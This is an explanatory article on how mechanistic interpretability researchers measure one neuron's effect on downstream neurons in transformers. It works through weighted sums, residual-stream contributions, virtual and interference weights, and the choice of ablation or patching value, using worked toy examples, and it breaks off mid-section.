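# Measuring whether a neuron's activation affects the outputs of downstream neurons

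## Neurons, activations and interventions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. In a feedforward network, the numbers move in one direction, from the input through successive layers to the output. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input, and the later neurons that this number can reach are downstream of that neuron. The activation may have little or no effect on a downstream neuron, which may give it almost no weight or be in a state where its own output would have been the same whatever the activation had been.

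To test whether a neuron's activation affects a later neuron, researchers change the activation directly and recompute everything that follows. The neuron they change is called the source neuron, and the later neuron they check for an effect is called the target neuron. These measurements are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal computations.

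### From weighted sum to activation

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which training has fixed, and adds up the products together with one more constant, the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. An activation function then turns the sum into the neuron's output. Stanford's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same recipe:

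pre-activation: z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + b

activation: f(z)

The function f has to be nonlinear, because a stack of weighted sums would collapse into a single weighted sum and the extra layers would add nothing. The simplest common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 has a pre-activation of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 on inputs 3 and 1, so its activation is also 4. If the second input rises to 6, the pre-activation falls to −1 and the neuron outputs 0. Raising the second input further lowers the pre-activation but leaves the output at 0, so later neurons receive the same value from this neuron.

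Language models mostly use smoother approximations of ReLU, without its sharp corner. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes two, Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) and GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At z = −1, where ReLU gives 0, GELU gives about −0.16 and Swish about −0.27. As a result, one neuron's effect on another can be exactly zero in a ReLU network but is nearly always nonzero, even if tiny, in a GELU network.

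### Feedforward layers in a transformer

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward block, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream without overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues described transformers this way in 2021 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers, and researchers still use their terms when they say that a layer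 "reads" from the residual stream and "writes" to it.

The neurons sit inside the feedforward block. In the notation of Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, slightly simplified, neuron i computes

a_i = f(w_i · norm(x))

where x is the residual stream at one position, w_i is the neuron's list of input weights, and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The neuron then adds its output vector, a fixed list of numbers of the same length as the stream, multiplied by a_i. A large activation writes a lot of that vector into the stream, and an activation of zero writes none. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons each, and the largest has 48 layers of 6,400.

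The norm step rescales the stream before the neuron reads it. LayerNorm, the older form, subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler form that omits the subtraction, has usually replaced it, according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). In both forms the divisor depends on the whole stream, so every neuron that writes to the stream slightly changes the scale of all the contributions that later neurons read, not only its own.

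Because of the running sum, a neuron in layer 3 can also affect a neuron in layer 20 without acting through any neuron between them. No single stored weight connects the two. This direct effect depends on how well the first neuron's output vector lines up with the second neuron's input weights.

Many current models use gated neurons, which have two lists of input weights and compute two weighted sums. A gated neuron applies the activation function to one sum, the gate, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron writes its output vector with the sign reversed. Finding out what a neuron does pass on requires running the model on actual input, because the weights show only what it could pass on. Gerstner and Schütze examined a gated neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, whose output vector corresponds closely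 to the word "again". The weights had led them to expect positive activations most of the time, but when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens, 67.7 percent of the neuron's activations combined a positive gate with a negative second factor, which makes the product negative.

With gated neurons, researchers also have to choose which number counts as the activation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses the value after the multiplication, just before it scales the output vector, as do Arora and colleagues. A practical reason to use neuron activations rather than the block's summed output is that, on grammatical-agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, they could account for the model's behaviour with groups of units about a hundred times smaller. They also treat the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units. This makes sense because the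 neuron has a different activation at each position, and a source at one position can affect a target at a later position only through attention.

### Correlation and intervention

Suppose someone records two neurons over thousands of inputs and finds that they rise and fall together. It is tempting to conclude that the earlier one drives the later one. A three-neuron network shows what can go wrong. Neuron H outputs 1 on 30 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. Neurons P and Q each copy H, and Q gives P no weight at all. P and Q now agree on every input, so anyone who sees P at 1 can be certain that Q is at 1 too. But if a researcher sets P to 1 by hand on every input, Q stays at 1 on 30 percent of them, exactly as before. H is a common cause, or confounder. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026), a mathematical paper on causation, works through the same case and writes the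 difference in two lines, here with the letters changed:

Pr(Q = 1 | P = 1) = 1

Pr(Q = 1 | do(P = 1)) = p

where p is the share of inputs on which H is 1. The upper line concerns inputs on which P happened to be 1. The lower line uses the do notation, in which do(P = 1) means that someone has forced P to be 1.

Forcing P to a value works because it removes H's influence on P. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2015), describe the operation as replacing the equation that normally determines the variable with a constant and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), add that this removes the influence of everything that used to feed the variable. Whatever still changes after that must have changed because of P. Transformers are full of common causes, since all the neurons in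 a feedforward block read the same stream, so correlations between neurons arise easily.

Later neurons may also depend on a neuron whose activation hardly varies and so cannot correlate with anything. In a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found twelve neurons whose activations were nearly constant across questions about capital cities. Setting all twelve activations to zero still cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 percent.

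Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's scheme to distinguish three questions: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for this particular input. Evidence that answers one question is not enough to answer the next. Whether a neuron's activation made a difference on a given input is a question of the third kind. In medicine or economics, such questions often can't be answered directly, because nobody can rerun the same case. Joshi and colleagues also consider such claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

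That worry seems overstated when the claim is about one named neuron and one chosen substitute value. A network's forward pass is ordinary arithmetic, and a researcher can repeat it on the same input with a single number changed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the low-level variables of a deep learning model can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision, unlike those of brains or economies. The worry is more serious when the claim is about a concept that the number supposedly represents, or about inputs in general.

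### Information that nothing uses

Interpretability researchers often claim that a neuron represents something, such as a plural subject or French text. The usual evidence is that the neuron activates on the right inputs, or that a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, can recover the property. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) separate methods that only observe a network from those that alter it. A probe only observes the network, and it can show that information is present. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between information that a network merely represents and information that its downstream computations use. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several disciplines, points out that a representation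 of where food is might be very useful, but cannot help explain how the system works if its format is inaccessible. If changing a neuron's activation changes nothing downstream, the claim that it represents French text describes what an observer could learn from the neuron but doesn't explain how the network produces its output.

Huang and Chang (2025) report such a case in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens, to count black shapes. They then copied the activations at one shape's patch from a run on a two-shape picture into a run on a one-shape picture. In the middle layers this changed the network's count from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the total rather poorly from such patches. In the final layers probe accuracy on those patches passed 90 percent, but copying them no longer changed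 the answer. The network's answer comes from a separate summary token, and Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by this depth attention has stopped carrying information from the patches to it. They replaced all the activations at a patch at once, so the result is about patches and not single neurons, but a neuron's activation can also match a property perfectly in a layer too late for anything to use it.

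In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the features a probe relies on differ from those that affect the model's answer. They used a probe that reads true-or-false judgements from the language model Gemma-2-9B, and split the model's activations into learned patterns, called features. They ranked the features by how heavily the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

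The real contrast is somewhat smaller than those figures suggest. The shared features were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them, which biased the comparison in their favour. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 percent. The probe's top features also did clearly better than chance. A good probe is some evidence that the model uses what the probe detects, but much weaker evidence than the probe's accuracy suggests.

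How selectively a neuron activates also doesn't reliably indicate whether it matters downstream. Hu and colleagues cite work on image networks in which a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task, and other work in which changing an interpretable unit did change the network's behaviour. Finding out whether a neuron with a clear meaning matters downstream therefore requires a test.

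### The effect of one neuron on another

The test compares two runs. Let x be the context, meaning the particular input and, with it, the state of all the other neurons. In the normal run the source neuron takes the value s(x) and the target neuron takes the value t(x). In the second run the input is the same, but a researcher overwrites the source's activation with another number, the replacement value s', and recomputes what depends on it. This is the intervention. The effect of s on t in context x is

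t(x) − t(x; do(s = s'))

that is, the target's normal value minus its value under the intervention. If the target falls from 5 to 3, the effect is 2, and the source was raising the target. If the target climbs from 5 to 6, the effect is −1, and the source was holding it down. Yavuz defines the effect of a group of neurons on a model's answer in the same way, as the normal value minus the value under intervention.

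Geiger and colleagues count one variable as directly dependent on another if changing the second changes the first in at least one setting of all the remaining variables. Almost any two connected neurons meet that standard. The effect in context x concerns only the setting that actually occurred, so it may well be zero even if changing one neuron would change the other in a different setting.

The formula leaves several choices to the researcher, and they can change the result. One is the replacement value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) defines a counterfactual as any activation that the component would not naturally take on the input, so the replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another chosen input. Replacing the activations of Yavuz's twelve neurons with zero had an effect, but replacing them with values from other questions had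 very little. The researcher must also decide whether to let the neurons between source and target respond to the change or hold them at their normal values.

Researchers must also choose what to measure at the target neuron. If changing the source lowers a ReLU neuron's pre-activation from −1 to −3, the source has affected the pre-activation, but the activation stays at 0, so the change has no effect further downstream. Researchers who care about a model's final answer often measure the model's output instead. Huang and Chang tracked the difference between the network's scores for "2" and "1", while Tiwari and colleagues counted flipped answers. A count of flips is easy to understand, but it leaves out effects too small to change the answer.

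### An example network

These choices are easier to follow in a network small enough to work through by hand. The source neuron, A, has activation a = 2. A second neuron, U, is in the same layer, so overwriting A's activation does not change U's. The network's two contexts differ only in U's activation, which is u = 0.5 in context 1 and u = 2 in context 2. The targets are four later neurons.

| Target | Formula | Value in context 1 | Value in context 2 |
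|---|---|---|---|
| B | ReLU(1.5a − 1) | 2 | 2 |
| C | ReLU(a + u − 3) | 0 | 1 |
| D | ReLU(2 + a − B) | 2 | 2 |
| E | min(a + u, 2) | 2 | 2 |

In context 1, for example, the pre-activation of C is 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. In context 2 it is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and C outputs 1.

B takes its input from A alone, and C from A and U. D receives A's activation twice, once directly with a positive weight and once through B with a negative weight. This arrangement is common in transformers, where A's contribution stays in the residual stream, so D can read it after B has. E adds a and u and caps the sum at 2. The cap is a different activation function from the others, but ReLU can reproduce it, since min(z, 2) equals 2 − ReLU(2 − z).

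Observing these two contexts cannot show which targets depend on A. A's activation is 2 in both, so it cannot correlate with anything, and U causes the only change in a target, which is in C.

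## Splitting a target neuron's input into contributions

Target C in the example network computes ReLU(a + u − 3), so A contributes 2 to its input (a weight of 1 times an activation of 2). A transformer neuron takes its input from the residual stream, where thousands of earlier outputs are already added together. Each output's share can still be calculated exactly, because the only operations before the activation function are multiplication, addition and one division.

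### The pre-activation as a sum

Knittel and Pfister write the stream at one token position as

x = c_1·u_1 + c_2·u_2 + c_3·u_3 + ...

Each u is an output vector and each c is the number that multiplies it, which for a neuron is its activation. An attention block's output splits the same way into attention dimensions, each with its own u and c. The token's embedding (the vector the model starts with at that position) and the biases are fixed vectors with c = 1. For a neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, the sum includes 33,792 earlier neurons and 9,216 attention dimensions.

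Let Z be the number by which LayerNorm divides the stream. LayerNorm's other main step, subtracting the mean, gives the same result on a sum as on each part separately, so one can centre every output vector in advance. LayerNorm also multiplies each entry by a fixed gain and adds a fixed constant, and one can fold both into the target's weights and bias. If w is the adjusted list of input weights and b the adjusted bias, the target's pre-activation is

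z = c_1·(w·u_1)/Z + c_2·(w·u_2)/Z + ... + b

with one term for each source. That term is the source's contribution. A source with an activation of 3, a dot product of 0.4 with the target's weights and a Z of 2 contributes 3 × 0.4 / 2 = +0.6. With a dot product of −0.4 it would contribute −0.6. For RMSNorm the same formula holds without the centring, and Z is the root mean square of the entries.

The dot product w·u_s acts as a weight between two neurons that no stored weight connects. Researchers call it a virtual weight, a term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021). Computing it requires no input text. OpenAI used such products in its code and data release *Automated interpretability* (2023) to list the most positively and negatively connected upstream and downstream neurons for each neuron in GPT-2 XL.

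The attention terms include the contribution of a source at an earlier token position. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, separate it out by holding the attention pattern at its values on the given input. Attention then becomes a fixed weighted sum, so a source at another position also contributes its activation times a weight. They mostly apply this to learned features, but the arithmetic is the same for neurons. Because the attention pattern is fixed, their sums leave out any influence a source has on where the model attends.

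### Connection strength, contribution and effect

Connection strength, contribution and effect on the target's output are easy to confuse. Connection strength is the virtual weight alone, which is the same for every input. Contribution also includes the source's activation and Z, so it changes with the context. The effect on the target's output depends on how the activation function transforms the target's total input. The table gives all three for A and C. Z is 1 because the example network has no normalisation. "Removing" A means setting its activation to zero.

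| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection strength from A to C | 1 | 1 |
| A's contribution to C | +2 | +2 |
| C's pre-activation, normal run | −0.5 | 1 |
| C's pre-activation, A removed | −2.5 | −1 |
| C's activation, normal run | 0 | 1 |
| C's activation, A removed | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of A on C's activation | 0 | 1 |

An active neuron with a strong connection to a target can still have no effect on the target's output. A's activation is 2 in both contexts, and its connection to C is strong by the standard of this network, since no other neuron has a larger weight into C. A therefore makes a large contribution, and removing it lowers C's pre-activation by 2 in each context. But in context 1, C is silent with or without A. Measuring A's activation or weight more carefully would not help predict the effect, because both are the same in the two contexts. C's other inputs determine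 whether the change in pre-activation changes C's output after the ReLU.

For a ReLU target with pre-activation z and a source with a positive contribution k, removing the source has an effect of

- 0, if z is zero or less
- z, if z is between 0 and k
- k, if z is k or more.

Context 2 is the middle case. A contributes 2 but its effect is only 1, because C's output cannot fall below zero.

A negative contribution can matter even when the target neuron is silent, because it may be what keeps the neuron silent. For example, if a neuron has a pre-activation of −0.5 and one source contributes −2, removing that source raises the pre-activation to 1.5 and the neuron becomes active.

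*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests connection strength as evidence of coupling in real models. It compares the alignment between a source's output vector and the weights with which later components read the stream against how strongly those components responded when the experimenters changed the source. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model. Strongly aligned pairs therefore tend to be strongly coupled, so the weights are a reasonable way to choose which pairs to test. However, the alignment measure ignores sign, and the paper claims only that it predicts the size of the coupling, not its exact value.

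With the smooth activation functions of most current language models, C's activation would almost never be exactly zero. If C used GELU instead of ReLU, its activation in context 1 would be about −0.15, and removing A would bring it to about −0.02. The effect of A would be about −0.14 instead of zero. Its sign would be the opposite of the contribution's, because GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises. In context 2, the effect would still be 1.

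Such small activations often matter little in practice. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations in each feedforward layer to zero and looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept 99 percent of its accuracy. Among the layer's internal values, this share was generally highest for the activations that scale the output vectors, and it was generally higher in larger models. The experiment set many small activations to zero together and measured accuracy on tasks, so it does not show that any particular small activation is harmless.

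Each of a gated neuron's two weighted sums splits exactly into contributions, but their product does not. A source may contribute heavily to the ungated sum and still have almost no effect if the gate is near zero. Knittel and Pfister dealt with this in their neuron-by-neuron tests by treating only the gate as the target.

### The shared divisor

The decomposition is exact for the run it was computed on, but it does not fully predict how the pre-activation would change if a researcher removed a source, because Z is computed from the whole stream and would change too. Suppose the terms before division add up to 6 and Z is 2, so the pre-activation is 3. A source whose dot product with the target's weights is zero contributes nothing to that sum, but if removing it lowers Z to 1.5, the pre-activation rises to 4.

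Researchers usually keep Z at its value from the normal run, which makes the arithmetic linear. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small (a head is one of the parallel units of an attention block), they computed the direct effect on the model's score for the correct next token, with Z fixed and with Z recomputed. On 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49 percent of the typical size of the true effect. In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

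An attention head writes far more into the stream than most single neurons, so the error for one neuron is probably usually smaller. A few "confidence neurons" in the last feedforward block of GPT-2 Medium are exceptions. They have large output vectors that raise or lower the scores of all possible next tokens by about the same amount. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so these neurons would appear to do almost nothing in a list of contributions. But when Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of any of the three strongest ones with its average, the model's predictions got worse. This effect disappeared in the version without LayerNorm, which suggests that these neurons work by changing Z. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it.

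### How many contributions a neuron needs

Knittel and Pfister tested whether a small subset of the tens of thousands of terms in each sum is enough, or whether every neuron depends a little on everything before it. They studied all the feedforward neurons in four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with gated neurons.

They first ranked the sources of each target by a relevance score:

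relevance = (w·u_s)² × Var(c_s/Z)

A source neuron's score is the variance of its contribution to the target over a sample of text. The score is high if the source's connection to the target is strong and its activation varies a lot. A source whose normalised activation never changes scores zero however strong the connection, because its contribution is constant, like part of the bias. The score takes little compute because the variance of the source's normalised activation is the same for every target. Knittel and Pfister estimate that variance once per source and multiply it by a dot product computed from the weights.

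For each target, they then kept the actual contributions of the top-ranked sources and the token embedding, replaced every other activation with its average over the sample (mean ablation), and recomputed the pre-activation. They measured the Pearson correlation between the recomputed and true pre-activations on text they had not used for the ranking. On the same text, they measured the AUROC for telling "meaningfully active" neurons (activation above 0.5) from the rest. This is the probability that a randomly chosen active case has a higher recomputed pre-activation than a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

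Keeping 10 percent of the sources gave strong correlations and high AUROC scores in all five models. Keeping 5 percent still gave an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. Results for Qwen2.5-0.5B varied more across layers and were worst in the middle layers. Keeping 1 percent was nearly enough in the first layer, but the token embedding seems to supply most of the input there, and the test always kept the embedding.

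Comparisons with other rankings on each model's middle layer suggest that how the sources are selected matters. Keeping a random 25 percent of the sources gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. Ranking sources by the variance of their activations, ignoring the target, did markedly worse than the full score, while ranking by connection strength alone came close to it in three of the GPT-2 models. So the weights mostly determine which neurons can influence a given target, although GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B clearly benefited from the variance term.

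Even fewer sources contribute much on any one input. Knittel and Pfister also set all but the most active 5 percent of upstream neurons to their average inactive value, and the results hardly changed. If a target keeps 10 percent of its sources and about 5 percent of those are active, only about 0.5 percent of all upstream neurons contribute much. For a target in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, that is about 170 neurons. The selected sources came disproportionately from the layers just before the target.

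These tests changed one target at a time and did not pass the resulting errors on to later layers. Knittel and Pfister therefore also kept only each neuron's selected sources in all layers at once and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Removing a random 25 percent of the connections raised perplexity noticeably, while removing the 25 percent with the lowest relevance barely changed it. They could not remove as many connections as in the single-neuron tests. In the two smaller GPT-2 models, relevance lost most of its advantage over the variance-only ranking as the share of sources kept fell from 10 to 5 percent. It lost this advantage at around 15 percent in the two larger GPT-2 models and between 25 and 15 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the selection applied to both sums in each gated neuron.

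The study is good evidence that most of a neuron's thousands of inputs can be replaced with their averages without much loss. It is much weaker evidence about whether one particular neuron affects another on a given input. Knittel and Pfister say they show that the subsets are sufficient, not necessary. Removing a neuron from the kept set might change nothing, and a smaller set might work just as well.

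The ranking is also the same for every input. Suppose a source contributes 5 to a target on one token in 10,000 and nothing otherwise. Its contribution has a variance of about 0.0025, so it ranks below a source whose contribution fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1, a variance of 0.01. But the rare source may well determine whether the target is active on that one token, even though removing it would barely change an average over many tokens. The neuron-by-neuron test also cannot detect any influence that a source has through normalisation, because the recomputed pre-activations use the Z of the normal run.

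### Interference weights

Some of the many small contributions may have no function. The residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 entries, and all 36,864 of the model's feedforward neurons write to it. At most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, so most pairs of neurons inevitably write in directions that overlap a little. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. A source may therefore have a small virtual weight to nearly every later neuron, even where the connection had no benefit in training.

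*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this in very small networks and relates it to superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. One of the networks has to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Ideally, each output would have a weight of 1 from its own input and 0 from the other 99, but this is impossible with only 20 numbers in between. The unwanted weights between different features are called interference weights.

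Olah and colleagues consider defining interference either as the difference between a network's actual weights and the ones it would have had without the compression, or as any weight whose removal does not make the network's predictions worse. In a second toy network, which squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, so ignoring small weights is not enough to separate them. They stress that the note is preliminary, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a compatible result on a toy network of this kind. A method trained to rank the virtual weights by importance could remove so many harmful ones that the network performed better than it had with all of them.

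Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a transformer trained on real text. The transformer has one layer and no normalisation, so its virtual weights are fixed products of its weight matrices. Of the virtual weights that run directly from the token "IN" to next-token scores, the largest raises the score for "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the right token after "IN" is "E", the weight raises the score for "utions", but other parts of the model lower that score so much that the probabilities hardly change. As with A and C in context 1, the source is active and the connection is strong, but the source has almost no effect on the output.

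Turner and colleagues also measured how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions on average. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect increased the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, compared with an error of about 3.3 at the end of training. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of the weights were at least slightly helpful on average, so the result doesn't mean that small weights are generally noise. Some of the largest weights were clearly useful, such as those connecting a feature for Chinese text to the beginnings of Chinese characters. These weights connect tokens, positions and learned features rather than individual neurons, but the cause is the same narrow stream.

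Data on which units are active together can help reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that are never active on the same text can still have large virtual weights between them. They therefore average a source's contribution over many inputs, counting it as zero where the target is inactive. For A and C over the two contexts, the plain average contribution is 2, while the restricted average is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, because C is inactive in context 1. This kind of weighting made many of a feature's top connections easier to interpret.

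The restriction is a problem when a source works by inhibition. On inputs where the source keeps its target silent, the source's contribution is not counted. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles inhibition poorly. To detect an inhibitory source, a researcher has to change its activation and see whether the target becomes active.

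## What to put in place of the activation

The measured effect of a neuron depends on the value that replaces its activation. In the example network, target B computes ReLU(1.5a − 1), where a is A's activation, so B outputs 2 when a is 2. If a researcher replaces A's activation with zero, B drops to 0, and the effect of A on B is 2. If the researcher instead uses A's average activation over a set of inputs, say 1.8, B outputs 1.7 and the effect is only 0.3. Both results are valid, but the first compares the normal run with one in which A contributes nothing, while the second compares it with one in which A has its average value.

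### Five replacement values

Zero ablation removes a transformer neuron's entire output vector from the residual stream, so the measured effect includes any part of the neuron's contribution that is the same on every input. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, which leaves that constant part in place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) expresses an attention head's output as its average plus a deviation on the given input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The same is true of a neuron. Neuron A contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 to B's pre-activation, of which 2.7 is the average contribution and 0.3 is the deviation. Mean ablation removes the 0.3. Zero ablation removes all 3, although B's output falls by only 2 because the ReLU stops it at zero.

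Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random. Activation patching also uses a value from another input, but the researcher chooses that input, usually to differ from the original in one respect, such as having a singular subject instead of a plural one. If the target changes, the neuron carries information about some difference between the two inputs, and the target responds to that information.

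Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed replacing the activation with the same constant on every input of a task, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to its normal ones.

Suppose the reference set has five inputs, on which A's activation is 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Contexts 1 and 2 are among these inputs. The table compares A's effect on target B in context 1 under all five replacements.

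| Replacement | Value written in | B's output | Effect on B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2 | What if A contributed nothing? |
| Mean | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | Does it matter that A differs from its average here? |
| Resampling | 0, 2, 2, 2 or 3 | 0, 2, 2, 2 or 3.5 | 0.1 on average | What if A had its value from some other input? |
| Patching from the fifth input | 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 | Does A carry a difference between these two inputs? |
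| Optimal constant | about 1.93 | 1.9 | 0.1 | How well can one fixed value stand in for A? |

The optimal constant here minimises B's squared error over the five inputs, whereas Li and Janson minimise the error in the model's final predictions. The average of 0.1 for resampling comes from effects of 2, 0, 0, 0 and −1.5, so the two large effects mostly cancel. Anyone who reports only the average over many random draws can miss this.

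The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference set used to compute the mean. Suppose a neuron is active on French text and inactive on everything else. Its mean over general text is near zero, so substituting that mean on a French sentence removes almost all of the neuron's contribution. Substituting its mean over French text, which is high, removes only what varies from one French sentence to the next.

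Li and Janson defend their choice by distinguishing two ways a replacement can do damage. In deletion, later components lose information about the input. In spoofing, the replacement gives them false information, so the network treats the input as a different one or has to combine contradictory signals. Li and Janson want to measure only deletion. Any replacement chosen without regard to the input deletes all the information the component carried about it, so any further damage must come from spoofing. The best constant minimizes this further damage. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they cannot do less damage than the best one. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random on each run, so its average damage cannot be lower than the best constant's.

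B's mean squared error over the five inputs follows this order, at 1.24 with the optimal constant, 1.28 with the mean, 2.48 with resampling and 4.85 with zero. The gaps are much wider in a real model. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing makes up most of what the older methods measure.

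Optimal ablation is less useful for measuring whether a neuron made a difference on one particular input. On a single input, the least damaging replacement is always the neuron's own activation, because it changes nothing. The method therefore requires a set of inputs, and it measures the neuron's importance over that whole set. It also counts any harm from removing a constant the network depends on as spoofing, although a missing constant is hardly false information about the input.

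### Zero as a value with a meaning

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A ReLU neuron often outputs zero, but later neurons may use that zero as a signal. The *interventions* lecture from Stanford's CS 221M demonstrates this with a small ReLU network that outputs the larger of two numbers, x and y. One neuron computes ReLU(y − x). When y is larger, this neuron is active and, through a strong negative weight, suppresses the neuron that would otherwise pass x to the output. With x = 3 and y = 5, the network outputs 5. If the comparison neuron is set to zero, x is no longer suppressed, so the network adds both numbers and outputs 8. A zero from this neuron means that y is not larger than x, so setting it to zero here gives later neurons false information as well as removing the original value.

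Language models contain a more extreme example. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) studies a few entries in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and vary little relative to their size. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on a standard collection of text to 5,729 in one model and to infinity in another. Setting them to their average values instead gave perplexities of 4.88 and 5.47. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which reviews this work, describes the entries as fixed but important biases. The model depends heavily on their presence but hardly at all on their variation. These are entries of the residual stream, not neurons, but a neuron could have the same role.

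Replacing activations with zero or with an average often gives similar results, for example when the average is itself close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares how much accuracy seven language models lose when the experimenters replace the activations of the most grammar-sensitive units with zero or with an average. The losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of the models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2. The experimenters used a single average over all the units in all layers, and in the five models with the highest correlations it was almost exactly zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same number. The comparison is more informative for GPT-2, where average activations are often well away from zero and the two methods give different results.

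The choice also matters more when researchers remove most of a network instead of a small part. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the components that a prediction depended on. When these components were removed, the results under zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When only these components were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros made the kept components look more sufficient partly because they also deleted the components that worked against the prediction.

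Replacing an activation with its mean can give the neuron a value it never takes. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half has a mean of 2. Resampling and patching avoid this problem because they only use values that the neuron takes on some input.

### Patching measures a contrast, ablation a level

Patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why in a simplified model. In this model, the sign of a score determines the network's decision. The score is a sum of contributions, like a target's pre-activation, and a neuron with weight β and activation α contributes β·α. The researcher runs the experiment on one input, the receiver, and takes the replacement value for patching from another, the donor, which leads to a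 different decision.

Patching replaces the neuron's activation on the receiver with its activation on the donor, so it changes the score by

β × (α on the donor − α on the receiver).

Ablation replaces the activation on the receiver with zero, so it changes the score by

−β × (α on the receiver).

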